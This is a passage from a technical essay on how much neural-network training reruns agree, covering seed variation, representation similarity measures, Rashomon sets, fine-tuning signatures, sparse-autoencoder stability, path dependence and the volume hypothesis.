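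Hidden units that have switched off may be part of the cause. A standard unit computes $\max(0,z)$ and passes back no gradient when $z$ is negative, so inputs that make $z$ negative do not change its incoming weights. Mutlu also trained networks with "leaky" units, which have a small slope for negative $z$. After 50,000 steps, these networks averaged a score of 0.115, against 0.155 for networks with standard units trained with the same step size, and they scored lower in all five pairs.

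The matched networks gave different answers on 3.06% of images, a lot for networks this accurate. After 10,000 steps, the two networks in a pair got 1.40% and 1.52% of test images wrong on average. At least one is wrong wherever they disagree, so they could disagree on at most 2.91% of those images. They disagreed on 2.74%, so if Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images, the paired networks hardly ever made the same mistake. A theorem by Jiang and colleagues, which Jordan discusses, implies that well-calibrated reruns of one recipe would disagree on only about 1.5%. The order of the tasks therefore probably changed the networks' answers more than a new seed would have.

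That comparison is indirect, because Mutlu compared only the two networks within each pair, never two networks with the same task order and different seeds. It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from the task order and how much any small early disturbance would have caused. Either way, the paired networks had different representations despite equal accuracy.

### When the difference is only a change of basis

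Two networks that differ inside may still hold the same information in different coordinates. Suppose one network's hidden activations are $h$, another's are $Mh$ for some invertible matrix $M$, and the second network's next layer applies $M^{-1}$ before continuing as the first network does. The two networks then give identical outputs on every input.

CKA is sensitive to many changes of this kind. Take a layer with two hidden units whose activations are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. Double the second unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights, which is the rescaling symmetry from the first section. The function is exactly the same, but the second unit now contributes four times as much to the table of inner products, and the CKA between the old layer and the new one is

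$$\frac{1+4}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+4^2}}\approx 0.857.$$

The difference score is 0.143, slightly above the average for Mutlu's matched pairs, so a score of that size does not prove that two networks compute anything different.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyse a simple model in which reruns can differ in just this way. It is a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it with a linear output layer. They prove that the training procedure determines whether the distances between encoded inputs agree across runs, because it selects the invertible map that the output layer undoes. (Trained networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of their predictions.)

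They also argue that studies reach conflicting conclusions about the same networks because the studies use measures of different strength. If a change to a hidden layer alters the distances between inputs but keeps the order of those distances, every input keeps the same nearest neighbours, but CKA can fall. The question of whether two networks have the same representation therefore needs an outcome label, as does the question of whether they behave the same.

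Another of Mutlu's experiments, which used linear probes, partly supports the change-of-basis reply. A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on a hidden layer's frozen activations. If it does well, a weighted sum of those activations can recover the information. Mutlu trained probes on all 20 pairs, varying the number of labelled examples.

| Labelled examples per digit | Average lead of the networks that learned 0–4 first (points of probe accuracy) |
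|---|---|
| 25 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

With 500 examples per digit, the two sets of probes matched in accuracy to within the half-point margin Mutlu had set, so information about the digits was almost equally accessible in both networks. A change of basis would produce this result, but so would other differences, since two probes can be equally accurate and still fail on different images.

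A change of basis alone cannot explain the disagreements on individual images, because it leaves every output unchanged. Paired networks that gave different answers for the same image must have computed different functions.

Even a pure change of basis can matter once training resumes. Suppose a linear output layer computes $w\cdot h(x)$ and takes one gradient step on the squared error for a single example $x'$. The step adds a multiple of $h(x')$ to $w$, so the output for any other input $x$ changes by the same multiple of $h(x)\cdot h(x')$. CKA compares tables of these inner products after centring them. The inner products determine how far learning from one example carries over to another, which matters most when examples are scarce.

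The probe results fit this account, since the lead was largest with the fewest labels. The evidence is modest. Only the difference at 50 examples was statistically significant, though it persisted when Mutlu repeated the probes from other starting weights. The same mechanism could help explain Yang and Park's finding that pretrained models with nearly equal losses generalised very differently after fine-tuning.

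A change of basis therefore makes no difference to someone who only runs the finished network, but it can matter to someone who fine-tunes it further, or who finds a direction for some concept in one run and tries to use the same direction in another.

### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) coined the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models fit the same data equally well but describe it differently. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of an event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best. Finding all of them is generally infeasible for a neural network. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) approximated the set by training pools of 100 networks and keeping those whose test accuracy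 was within $\epsilon$ of the best in the pool. They varied only the initial weights in one pool, only the data order in another, only the dropout in a third, and all three in a fourth.

They distinguish three properties of the models in a set:

| Property | What it describes | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Solution-space multiplicity | How many near-optimal models exist | Number of networks in the set |
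| Predictive multiplicity | How much these models disagree on individual inputs | Ambiguity: the share of test examples on which at least two networks in the set give different answers |
| Decision-basis multiplicity | Whether models that give the same answer rely on different parts of the input | Overlap between the input features that matter most to each network |

Any of these can be high while the others are low. A hundred copies of one network form a large set with no disagreement. The two classifiers in the first section, which have equal scores but no mistakes in common, form a tiny set with an ambiguity of 20%. If a weather dataset gives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, one model can use the first column and another the second. They will make identical predictions from different features until someone enters a wrong temperature in one column.

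On three datasets of numerical measurements, varying the initial weights usually produced the smallest sets, but also the highest ambiguity and the least overlap in important features. Varying the data order or the dropout produced larger sets whose members agreed more. For example, on a dataset of spoken letters, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across initial weights and 0.9 across dropout seeds, so fewer of the networks with different initial weights came close to the best one in their group. The size of a set depends on how widely accuracy varies, while its ambiguity depends on which examples each network gets wrong. Adding a network to a set can never lower its ambiguity, so other things being equal, the smaller sets should have been less ambiguous.

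Ambiguity also can't be compared directly with the disagreement rates in earlier sections, because a single differing prediction in a set of a hundred networks is enough to make an image ambiguous. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50%, whereas two of Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed on about 11% of the same images.

The size of the set is a poor measure of how many solutions exist. Its share of the pool estimates the capture probability, which is the chance that a run finishes within $\epsilon$ of the best. If every run reached the same solution, that share would be 100%. Small pools also give poor estimates of the share. When Apicella and colleagues drew random samples of ten networks from their pools, the typical estimate was 14 percentage points away from the figure for the full pool.

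On the two image datasets, the source of the randomness made much less difference. This resembles Summers and Dinneen's result, but Apicella and colleagues used one type of network for images and another for the numerical data, so they can't tell whether the network or the data was responsible. They also caution that lists of important features don't establish what caused a prediction. Their four methods of scoring features ranked the sources of randomness similarly, but such methods can disagree about a single network.

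### A fine-tuned model and its reruns

These networks were all trained from scratch, but fine-tuning runs share a starting point. To study what fine-tuning changes, researchers usually compare one base model with one fine-tuned version of it. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that difference a second fine-tuning run would reproduce.

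Chen and colleagues' measurements rely on sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrite each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. For Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the team used an existing dictionary of 32,768 features for each of two layers. They ran 500 ordinary texts through the model, measured how strongly each feature in the earlier layer was active together with each feature in the later one, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the share of all pairs on either model's list that appear on only one of the lists.

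They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes a command for another program. Each run took 29 steps. Runs that differed only in the seed ended up 0.034 to 0.038 apart, and each was 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. Changing the seed made more than half as much difference as the fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, reruns were 0.022 to 0.026 apart and about 0.045 from the base.

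For Qwen, these distances mean that each fine-tuned model has about 300 pairs on its list that aren't on the base model's, and that two reruns differ by about 180. If the two runs had made entirely different changes, they would differ by about 600. So roughly 70% of the changes in one run also occur in the other. Someone with only one fine-tuned model couldn't tell which of the 300 replacements were reproducible.

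The measurement is sensitive to the type of graphics chip used. When Chen and colleagues recomputed the lists for the same models on a different type of chip, the lists moved by 0.03 to 0.037, about as much as a new seed would move them. This had already misled them in a comparison of models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Longer DPO training at first seemed to push more runs away from the base. The number of runs, out of four, that lay further from the base than any two runs lay from each other rose from 0 after 12 steps to 2 after 29 and 4 after 60. When they computed every list on one type of chip, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim.

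An internal measure can miss a change, just as a behavioural test can. Chen and colleagues trained more models by reinforcement learning and found that, on their internal measure, these models were no further from the base model than from each other, even though one had improved from 53% to about 89% on function calls. They don't conclude that its behaviour changed while its internals stayed the same, because they measured accuracy on function calls but compared feature pairs on ordinary text.

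They also do not claim that fine-tuning on example answers gave the model a new mechanism. Disrupting the features whose connections were new after fine-tuning did affect the model's output. But relative to the effect of disrupting features only on the base model's list, this effect was smaller in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, whereas a new mechanism should have made it larger.

### How much a few reruns can certify

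By Chen and colleagues' calculation, the fine-tuned Qwen model is further from its base than reruns usually are from each other, by 17.8 standard deviations. That sounds conclusive. Yet they prove that four reruns can't give a p-value below 1/5 without further assumptions. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.)

Here "no real effect" means that the base is just like another run. More precisely, the base and its $k$ descendants are exchangeable: relabelling which of the $k+1$ models is the base would change no probabilities. Call a model the odd one out if it is further from every other model than any of those others are from each other. The proof has three steps:

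1. At most one model can be the odd one out. Suppose that A and C both were, and choose any third model, G. Because A is the odd one out, A is further from G than C is. Because C is the odd one out, C is further from G than A is. These can't both be true.
2. Under exchangeability, each of the $k+1$ models has the same chance of being the odd one out.
3. At most one of these $k+1$ equally likely events can happen, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The chance that the base is the odd one out is therefore at most $1/(k+1)$.

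The argument doesn't depend on how far away the odd one out is, so a bigger effect doesn't improve the guarantee. Comparing more pairs doesn't help either. Four runs form six pairs, but pairs that share a run aren't independent, so the limit remains 1/5. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, all of which were further from the base than any two were from each other, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21.

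The limit is weak because exchangeability assumes very little. It allows for a process that produces exactly one extreme outlier in every batch of five models, and the base would then be that outlier one time in five. Someone who finds such a process implausible can reasonably treat 17.8 standard deviations as much stronger evidence than 1/5 suggests. But that judgement relies on a belief about how runs vary, much as the estimates from restarts relied on a prior for the sizes of unseen basins.

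Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four models fine-tuned on example answers were further from the base than any of the four DPO models. If the recipe made no difference, all 70 ways of assigning four of the eight models to the first recipe would be equally likely. Only two of these separate the groups completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. This is evidence that the two recipes have different effects, but it doesn't show which difference between them was responsible. The learning rates, for example, also differed by a factor of ten.

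The weakest part of the argument is treating the base as one more run. Every run started from the base, so there is no obvious reason why swapping the base with a run should leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose fine-tuning only moved each run the same distance from the base in its own random direction. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem two runs would end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the base. The base would be in the middle and would almost never be the odd one out. Finding that it was the odd one out would then be much stronger evidence than $1/(k+1)$ indicates. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their own distances behave this way.

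The choice also affects what counts as a shared change. After 29 steps, the DPO models were about as far from each other as from the base (0.032 and 0.033), so about half of the changes in one run also occurred in another. If the base is just another run, this overlap doesn't indicate a common effect, because pairs found only in the base would be missing from every other list and would look like shared losses. If the runs depart independently from the base, they should share few changes, and half is a lot. Even then, some overlap is likely without any common effect of the training data, since pairs that only just made the list are the first to drop out under any disturbance. Chen and colleagues describe results like this as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

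### Agreement as a sign of the right decomposition

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, also use seeds to check their tools. They decompose one network several times, using the same method with different seeds. The network stays the same, so any differences in the results are between descriptions of it.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reason that if repeated runs converge on the same parts, that suggests those parts are the right ones. Their method splits the weight matrices of a language model into simple pieces, only a few of which should matter for any input. They applied it to a model with 67 million parameters, matched each piece to the most similar piece from another run, and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders, which imitate a layer of the network using a dictionary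 of sparsely active features.

| Method | Average similarity across seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight decomposition, directions that pieces read from | 0.52 |
| Weight decomposition, directions that pieces write to | 0.48 |
| Weight decomposition before training (either kind of direction) | 0.13 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained to reproduce the model's final output | 0.44 |

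The pieces of the weight decomposition agree across seeds far more than chance would explain, but less than those of transcoders trained in the usual way. However, the weight decomposition preserved the model's predictions better than those transcoders did with the same number of active parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much to emphasise agreement across seeds. They think there may be "an entire space" of equally good decompositions, all faithful to the network's mechanisms. They consider agreement desirable but think faithfulness is probably closer to what such methods should aim for.

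Sparse autoencoders can differ greatly between training runs. EleutherAI, a research group, trained two on the same layer of a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different initial weights. Each had 32,768 latents. The researchers paired up the latents of the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 both between the directions that detect the latents and between the directions they add back. Only about 53% of latents were shared. Many of the rest had clear interpretations, so they weren't simply noise.

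Adding a third seed reduced the share of the first autoencoder's latents without a match from 47% to 35%. If every latent had the same independent 53% chance of appearing in each new run, the share would have fallen to about 22%. Some latents therefore seem to appear in nearly every run and others only rarely. Frequently active latents were more likely to recur, although there were many exceptions.

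Some of this instability may again be a change of basis. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features vary with the seed while the space they span does not. Two autoencoders could then capture the same information but divide it into different features. That would reassure someone who wants to know what information a layer holds more than someone who wants to treat each feature as a separate part of the network.

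Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is one correct set of features. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed dictionary, that the directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size can describe every activation exactly with at most $K$ directions each, apart from reordering the directions. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many directions for some activations.

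As with ridge regression, the uniqueness follows from the assumptions, so repeated runs aren't needed to establish it, but here it is uncertain whether real networks satisfy those assumptions. The theory also explains why autoencoders might disagree even if one correct dictionary exists. An autoencoder with fewer latents than features should recover the most common features first, which fits EleutherAI's finding that frequently active latents recur more often.

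Peng and colleagues tested this prediction on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in autoencoders of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. EleutherAI had instead found that larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds. The results don't directly conflict, because Peng and colleagues varied the autoencoder's size and training data, while EleutherAI varied the seed.

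Varying the data can be a much harder test than varying the seed. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, always gives the same answer on the same data, barring ties, so it would pass any check for agreement across seeds, whether or not the network uses those directions. When Peng and colleagues compared results from five different training datasets, pairs of autoencoders shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal components, the share was mostly zero and never more than 15%.

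## Solutions that ordinary seeds do not reach

Even if every seed gives the same result under fine-grained tests of behaviour and internals, the runs may have missed alternatives that matter. More seeds don't help much, because they all use the same training recipe and are unlikely to turn up a solution that the recipe almost never reaches. Researchers have instead deliberately changed the training to look for other solutions, and have estimated how much of weight space a solution occupies without counting runs.

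### Path dependence and the one-in-10^15 outcome

AI safety researchers discuss this problem in terms of path dependence, which is how sensitive a model's final behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, a network that happens to learn feature A early might go on to learn C, while one that learns B early might go on to learn D, where C and D are mutually exclusive. A small early change then determines the final model, and inspecting the model halfway through training gives a good idea of how it will turn out. If path dependence is low, the order of learning makes no difference to the final model. The network may eventually learn all the features, or a better mechanism may appear late in training and replace the earlier ones. An early intervention would then have no lasting effect, and a model that passed a safety check halfway through training might fail it at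 the end.

Different seeds can keep producing the same model even if the training path matters. An attractor could take in all but one in $10^{15}$ randomly initialised runs, and a simple nudge could still send training somewhere else. Finding that other outcome by rerunning would be impractical, since a 95% chance of reaching it once would require about $3\times10^{15}$ runs, which would take 95 million years at one run per second.

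The objection is usually put in terms of bits, where one bit is one doubling of a probability. To make the rare outcome nearly certain, a change to the training has to supply

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{10^{-15}} = 15\log_2 10 \approx 49.8 \text{ bits},$$

or about 50 doublings. That would be a lot to ask of luck, but a change of recipe replaces the distribution that the runs come from, so it can supply all 50 doublings at once. The linear model in the first section is an extreme case: a different starting point turned a solution with probability zero into a certainty.

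The objection's example is a small network that separates two classes of points. If training penalizes large weights for about the first 100 steps and then drops the penalty, the network settles on a different boundary from the one it finds when trained with no penalty at all. It keeps the different boundary for at least 5,000 more steps.

One can reply to the objection by accepting all of this but disputing the name "path-dependent", because the path hardly matters over the runs that the recipe actually produces. This is right for someone who only wants to predict the next rerun, since even in a million reruns, an outcome with probability $10^{-15}$ has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning up. But people do change recipes by adding a training stage, fixing a bug, or copying another laboratory's method with different settings, and the agreement between the old runs gives no direct evidence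 about the new ones. Counting runs also couldn't establish a figure like $10^{-15}$, since a thousand agreeing runs only bound the chance of a different outcome at 0.3%.

The attractor argument shows that repeated runs can reliably give the same result even when that result is sensitive to changes in the training recipe. It doesn't show that simple changes to training can lead the networks people use to other good solutions. Showing that requires experiments.

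### Starting from random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, changed only where training starts. Their networks were image classifiers of that period, trained from scratch. Before the real training, they did the following:

1. Make several copies of every training image, and black out a random subset of pixels in each copy.
2. Give every copy a random label.
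3. Train the network until it has memorised these labels.

They then trained the network in the usual way, on the original images with the correct labels. They call the memorising network an adversarial initialisation, although it can be made without knowing the loss landscape or even the correct labels. They tried four network designs on four datasets, with five seeds for each setup. The table gives the results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, where all the networks fitted the training labels essentially perfectly.

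| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy from a random start (%) | Test accuracy from an adversarial start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With random cropping and flipping of images | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

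In the first row, the random and adversarial starts both led to solutions that fit the training set perfectly, but the two solutions are 29 points apart. The spread across seeds was only about 0.2 points from the random start and 0.9 from the adversarial one, so someone who had run just one of these recipes five times might have concluded that the data determine the solution.

Plain training seems only to adjust the memorising network. Relative to the size of the final weights, it moved the weights by 0.21 from this adversarial start, compared with 0.95 from a random one. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that plain gradient descent converges to a nearby perfect fit when there is one.

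With all three standard additions (the last row), the same bad start made no difference to test accuracy, and any two of the three nearly removed its effect. So for this intervention and this label, the plain recipe is highly path-dependent and the full recipe isn't. Because path dependence here varies with the recipe, it makes little sense to ask whether neural network training in general is path-dependent. Modern recipes usually include some of these additions, but a short fine-tuning run has much less time to move away from its start than these networks had in 350 passes through the data.

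Training can stay at a solution that runs from ordinary random weights practically never reach. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reuses the adversarial method to make a network with 100% training accuracy, zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary minibatch training would not change this network, because it already fits every example, so the gradient is zero on every batch and the choice of batch adds no noise. When training added random noise to the labels, the gradients were no longer zero, and the network left the bad solution and came within one percentage point of the accuracy that ordinary training reaches from a random start.

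### One hundred and sixty models that looked at one corner

A bad minimum is a rather artificial alternative, since a classifier that is wrong 44% of the time would be of little use. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) looked for alternatives that someone might prefer. Networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that predicts the labels and ignore more complicated patterns that also predict them. If birds in the training photographs usually appear against blue sky, a network can learn to recognise the sky instead of the birds.

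To study this tendency, Teney and colleagues built images out of four blocks: a handwritten digit (MNIST), a photographed house number (SVHN), a piece of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a small photograph (CIFAR-10). In the training images, all four blocks indicated which of two classes was correct. They also made four test sets. In each, only one block still indicated the class and the other three were random, so a network that ignored the informative block would score about 50%.

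One experiment was run five times, each time with 32 small networks that differed only in their seeds. All 160 networks relied on the digit alone. By Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula, 160 agreeing runs give a probability of 0.99 that no other outcome exists. Without a prior, the chance that a run reaches another outcome is below 1.9% at the 95% confidence level. That bound may well be correct for this recipe. The 0.99 is misleading if read as a statement about the data, which was built to contain three other informative blocks.

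Teney and colleagues reached the other patterns by training the networks together and penalising similarity. For a classifier $g_i$ with input $h$, the gradient $\nabla g_i(h)$ shows which parts of the input would change its top score. If two classifiers rely on the same parts, their gradients point in similar directions and have a large inner product. The networks minimise

$$\sum_i R(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k),$$

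where $R(g_i)$ is the ordinary training loss of network $i$, the $h_k$ are the training inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 networks on each test set, averaged over the five repetitions. The last column is for networks trained on images in which only that block was informative, which is roughly the best this design can do.

| Informative block | Different seeds only (%) | With the diversity penalty (%) | Trained on that block alone (%) |
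|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7 | 95.6 | 99.7 |
| House number | 50.0 | 81.8 | 89.7 |
| Clothing | 51.2 | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Photograph | 50.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

In all five repetitions, the 32 networks trained with the penalty together used every block, with each network typically using just one. Because each network's training depends on all the others, the networks are not independent draws, and the share that use the photograph doesn't estimate a capture probability. The results do prove that solutions using the photograph exist and that gradient descent can find them.

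The experiment doesn't show equally accurate alternatives. A network that uses only the photograph gets about 61% right on new images, so an ordinary test would show that it is worse than one that uses the digit. But accuracy on images like the training data is the wrong criterion for someone who wants the network to recognise the photograph. In the paper's words, the data "lacks the information to prefer one over the other". The preference for the digit comes from the training recipe, so rerunning the recipe produces the same preference.

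The gains on real images were much smaller. On photographs of people's activities, where the background predicted the activity in the training set but not in the test set, the best of 64 networks scored 64.9% with different seeds and 67.1% with the penalty. Either the useful alternatives are rarer in real photographs or the penalty is not effective at finding them.

### How often training finds each function

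Changing the training can show that an alternative solution exists, but not how likely the original recipe is to reach it. The obvious way to estimate that likelihood is to run the recipe a very large number of times. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did this for small networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* and compared the counts with a measurement made without gradient descent training.

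In their main experiment, they trained a million networks from random starting weights to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images, and stopped each network as soon as it fitted the training set perfectly. Their outcome label was the complete list of a network's answers on 100 test images, which they call a function. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible lists. The share of runs that give list $f$ estimates its capture probability, $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f)$.

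The second quantity, $P_{\mathrm{B}}(f)$, is based on random sampling instead of training. One could estimate it by drawing random weights many times, discarding every network that doesn't fit the training set, and recording how often the remaining ones give list $f$. Almost no random network would fit 10,000 labels, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that a random network approaches as its layers become very wide. $P_{\mathrm{B}}(f)$ measures volume. It is the share of the weights fitting the training data that also compute $f$, with each setting weighted by how likely it is as a random start.

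The training runs and the Gaussian process agreed surprisingly well. 913 lists appeared both in the training runs and in a million samples from the Gaussian process, and these lists made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the samples. A few tens of lists accounted for 90% of each. The average error rates were 1.88% for training and 1.61% for sampling. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards solutions that generalise well is already present before training, in how weights map to functions, and that gradient descent mostly inherits it.

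If that holds in general, it would be very useful here, because one can calculate the volume of a solution that no run has reached. Mingard and colleagues did this for lists with many wrong answers, using a further approximation. They found that the volume fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors and varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. For the rarest solutions, they could only conjecture that capture probabilities fall in the same way, because a list that turns up once in $10^{50}$ runs is too rare to count.

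Training and sampling do not always find the same functions. When the researchers gave 20% of the training images random labels and used 50 test images, the functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the sampling probability but only 24.3% of the training probability. About three-quarters of the training runs therefore ended at functions that the sampling had missed. The average error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for sampling. The researchers' explanation is that volume dominates only when the differences in volume are enormous. With noisy labels, they argue, the differences are smaller, and other features of the training process have more influence on where a run ends.

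A hundred yes-or-no answers describe a network only coarsely. Mingard and colleagues note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs required, so nobody could repeat the experiment for the full output of a language model.

### Why volume and capture probability can differ

Volume is the size of the set of weights where a run could end, but capture probability depends on where runs start and how training changes the weights. A wide, flat region can therefore be harder to reach than a narrow one that the loss slopes down to from all around.

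The two-valley function from the first section shows the difference. Suppose that any point with a loss below −0.1 is good enough. These points span a length of 0.32 in the shallow valley and 0.92 in the deep valley, so guessing at random until a point is good enough ends in the deep valley 74% of the time. Gradient descent from a random start ends there only 58% of the time, because its probability of reaching a valley depends on the width of that valley's basin rather than the length of the stretch that is good enough.

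Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, express the relation between the two in an equation. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of weight space in which the training loss is low. Let $\mu_0(A)$ be the probability that a freshly initialised network lies in $A$, and let $\bar f_A$ be the average factor by which training has increased the probability density there. Then the probability that training ends in $A$ is $\mu_0(A)\,\bar f_A$, and

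$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{\bar f_A}{\bar f_B}.$$

The first term on the right compares volumes, and the second is the effect of training. The volume ratio is 2.9 in favour of the deep valley, but the ratio of capture probabilities is only about 1.4, so training must have concentrated runs about half as strongly in the deep valley's good stretch as in the shallow one's.

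A measurement of volume captures just the first term of the equation, which depends only on the network design and the initial distribution. The data order, step size, penalties and any earlier training stage all affect the second term. The adversarial initialisation in Liu and colleagues' experiment left the volume of every region unchanged, but it changed the second term enough that an outcome seen in none of five runs from an ordinary random start occurred in every run from the adversarial one.

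### Measuring the volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose also have a method for estimating the first term near a particular trained network, the anchor. They define its neighbourhood as the weights one can reach by moving from the anchor in a straight line without the behaviour ever changing by more than a set amount. Their usual measure of change is the KL divergence from the anchor's predictions, with a limit of 0.01. The estimate works like this:

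1. Choose a random direction $u$ in weight space.
2. Move away from the anchor in that direction, and find the distance $r(u)$ at which the divergence reaches the limit.
3. Repeat for many directions, and average $r(u)^n$, where $n$ is the number of weights.

The volume is this average multiplied by a constant that depends only on $n$. In two dimensions, the area is $\pi$ times the average of $r^2$. When all the distances are equal, this is the area of a circle, $\pi r^2$.

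The estimate is correct on average but nearly always far too low. For an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, half of all directions from the centre give an area less than a fifth of the true one, and a few directions close to the long axis give areas large enough to raise the average to the true value. In a network with 31 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another counts about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much, so the largest distance in the sample practically determines the estimate, and a random sample will miss the longest directions. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for doing so. They identify these directions from running averages that Adam, a common optimiser, already keeps. They treat the result as a lower bound because large overestimates are extremely unlikely.

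Pythia 31M is a small language model. The chance that random initial weights would land in the trained model's neighbourhood is estimated at 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, far smaller than the attractor argument's one in $10^{15}$. Yet training reached the model in a single run. So even if a certain kind of behaviour occupies a tiny volume of weight space, training may still be likely to produce it.

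Part of the reason is that the neighbourhood belongs to one network, and many other networks may behave acceptably. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that minima that generalise equally well can each be small and still take up a large volume together if there are enough of them. A million small regions have more total volume than one region a thousand times the size of each. Calculating how likely a *behaviour* is would mean adding up the volumes of all the regions that show it, including those nobody has found. The number of unseen regions was also the unknown in multistart.

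Comparing two neighbourhoods is more informative than looking at either alone. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for doing badly on held-out images. The poisoned network still fitted its training data but generalised worse, and by the end of training its neighbourhood had the smaller estimated volume. They could detect this difference even on data where the two networks behaved the same. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger neighbourhood, until the order reversed after about 30,000 steps.

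For future work, they suggest measuring the neighbourhoods of *starting* weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. This would be almost exactly the capture probability.

### When volume predicts where training ends

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well because good solutions take up most of the low-loss region. If this is right, people who can't do a thousand training runs could learn something from volume alone about outcomes they haven't seen. The evidence is divided. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) start from two studies that seem to contradict each other. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the network fitted the training data, and found that the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics, and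 found that the largest share of low-loss networks generalised about as well as trained ones, or better. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the first study used at most 32 training examples and the second used many more.

They tested the sizes in between on networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1. A network with 75,958 such weights has $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings, far too many to list, and hardly any of them fit the data. They therefore used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that avoids getting stuck. At each step it flips the signs of a few weights and measures the new combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination, and it is more likely to accept a move to a combination with a low estimate. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate. Once the walk visits every combination about equally often,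 the estimates are proportional to the true numbers.

Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images, in tests of three network designs on two datasets. Volume therefore predicts the outcome better when there are more data, at least up to 600 images on simple tasks. Similarly, when Mingard and colleagues increased their training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images, capture probability matched volume more closely.

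Whether the volume hypothesis holds depends on the network's shape as well as the amount of data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a deep network, when the layers are wide compared with the number of layers. Most of the solutions that fit the data then generalise badly, but gradient descent still finds good ones. Reruns would therefore agree on an outcome that takes up very little of the volume of solutions that fit the data.

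Volume is therefore a rough guide for networks trained from scratch on plenty of clean data. Small fine-tuning datasets don't match those conditions well. A fine-tuning run also starts from one pretrained checkpoint, so only the volume of nearby solutions matters. What that volume predicts about the run is a separate question.

### What surrounds a pretrained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, sampled that neighbourhood directly. They took pretrained language models, added a small random number to every weight, and tested the result without any further training. If $\theta$ is the list of pretrained weights and $s$ the score on a task, their solution density is

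$$\delta(m)=P\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big],$$

the chance that a random perturbation $\epsilon$ improves the score by at least $m$. They drew each entry of $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001.

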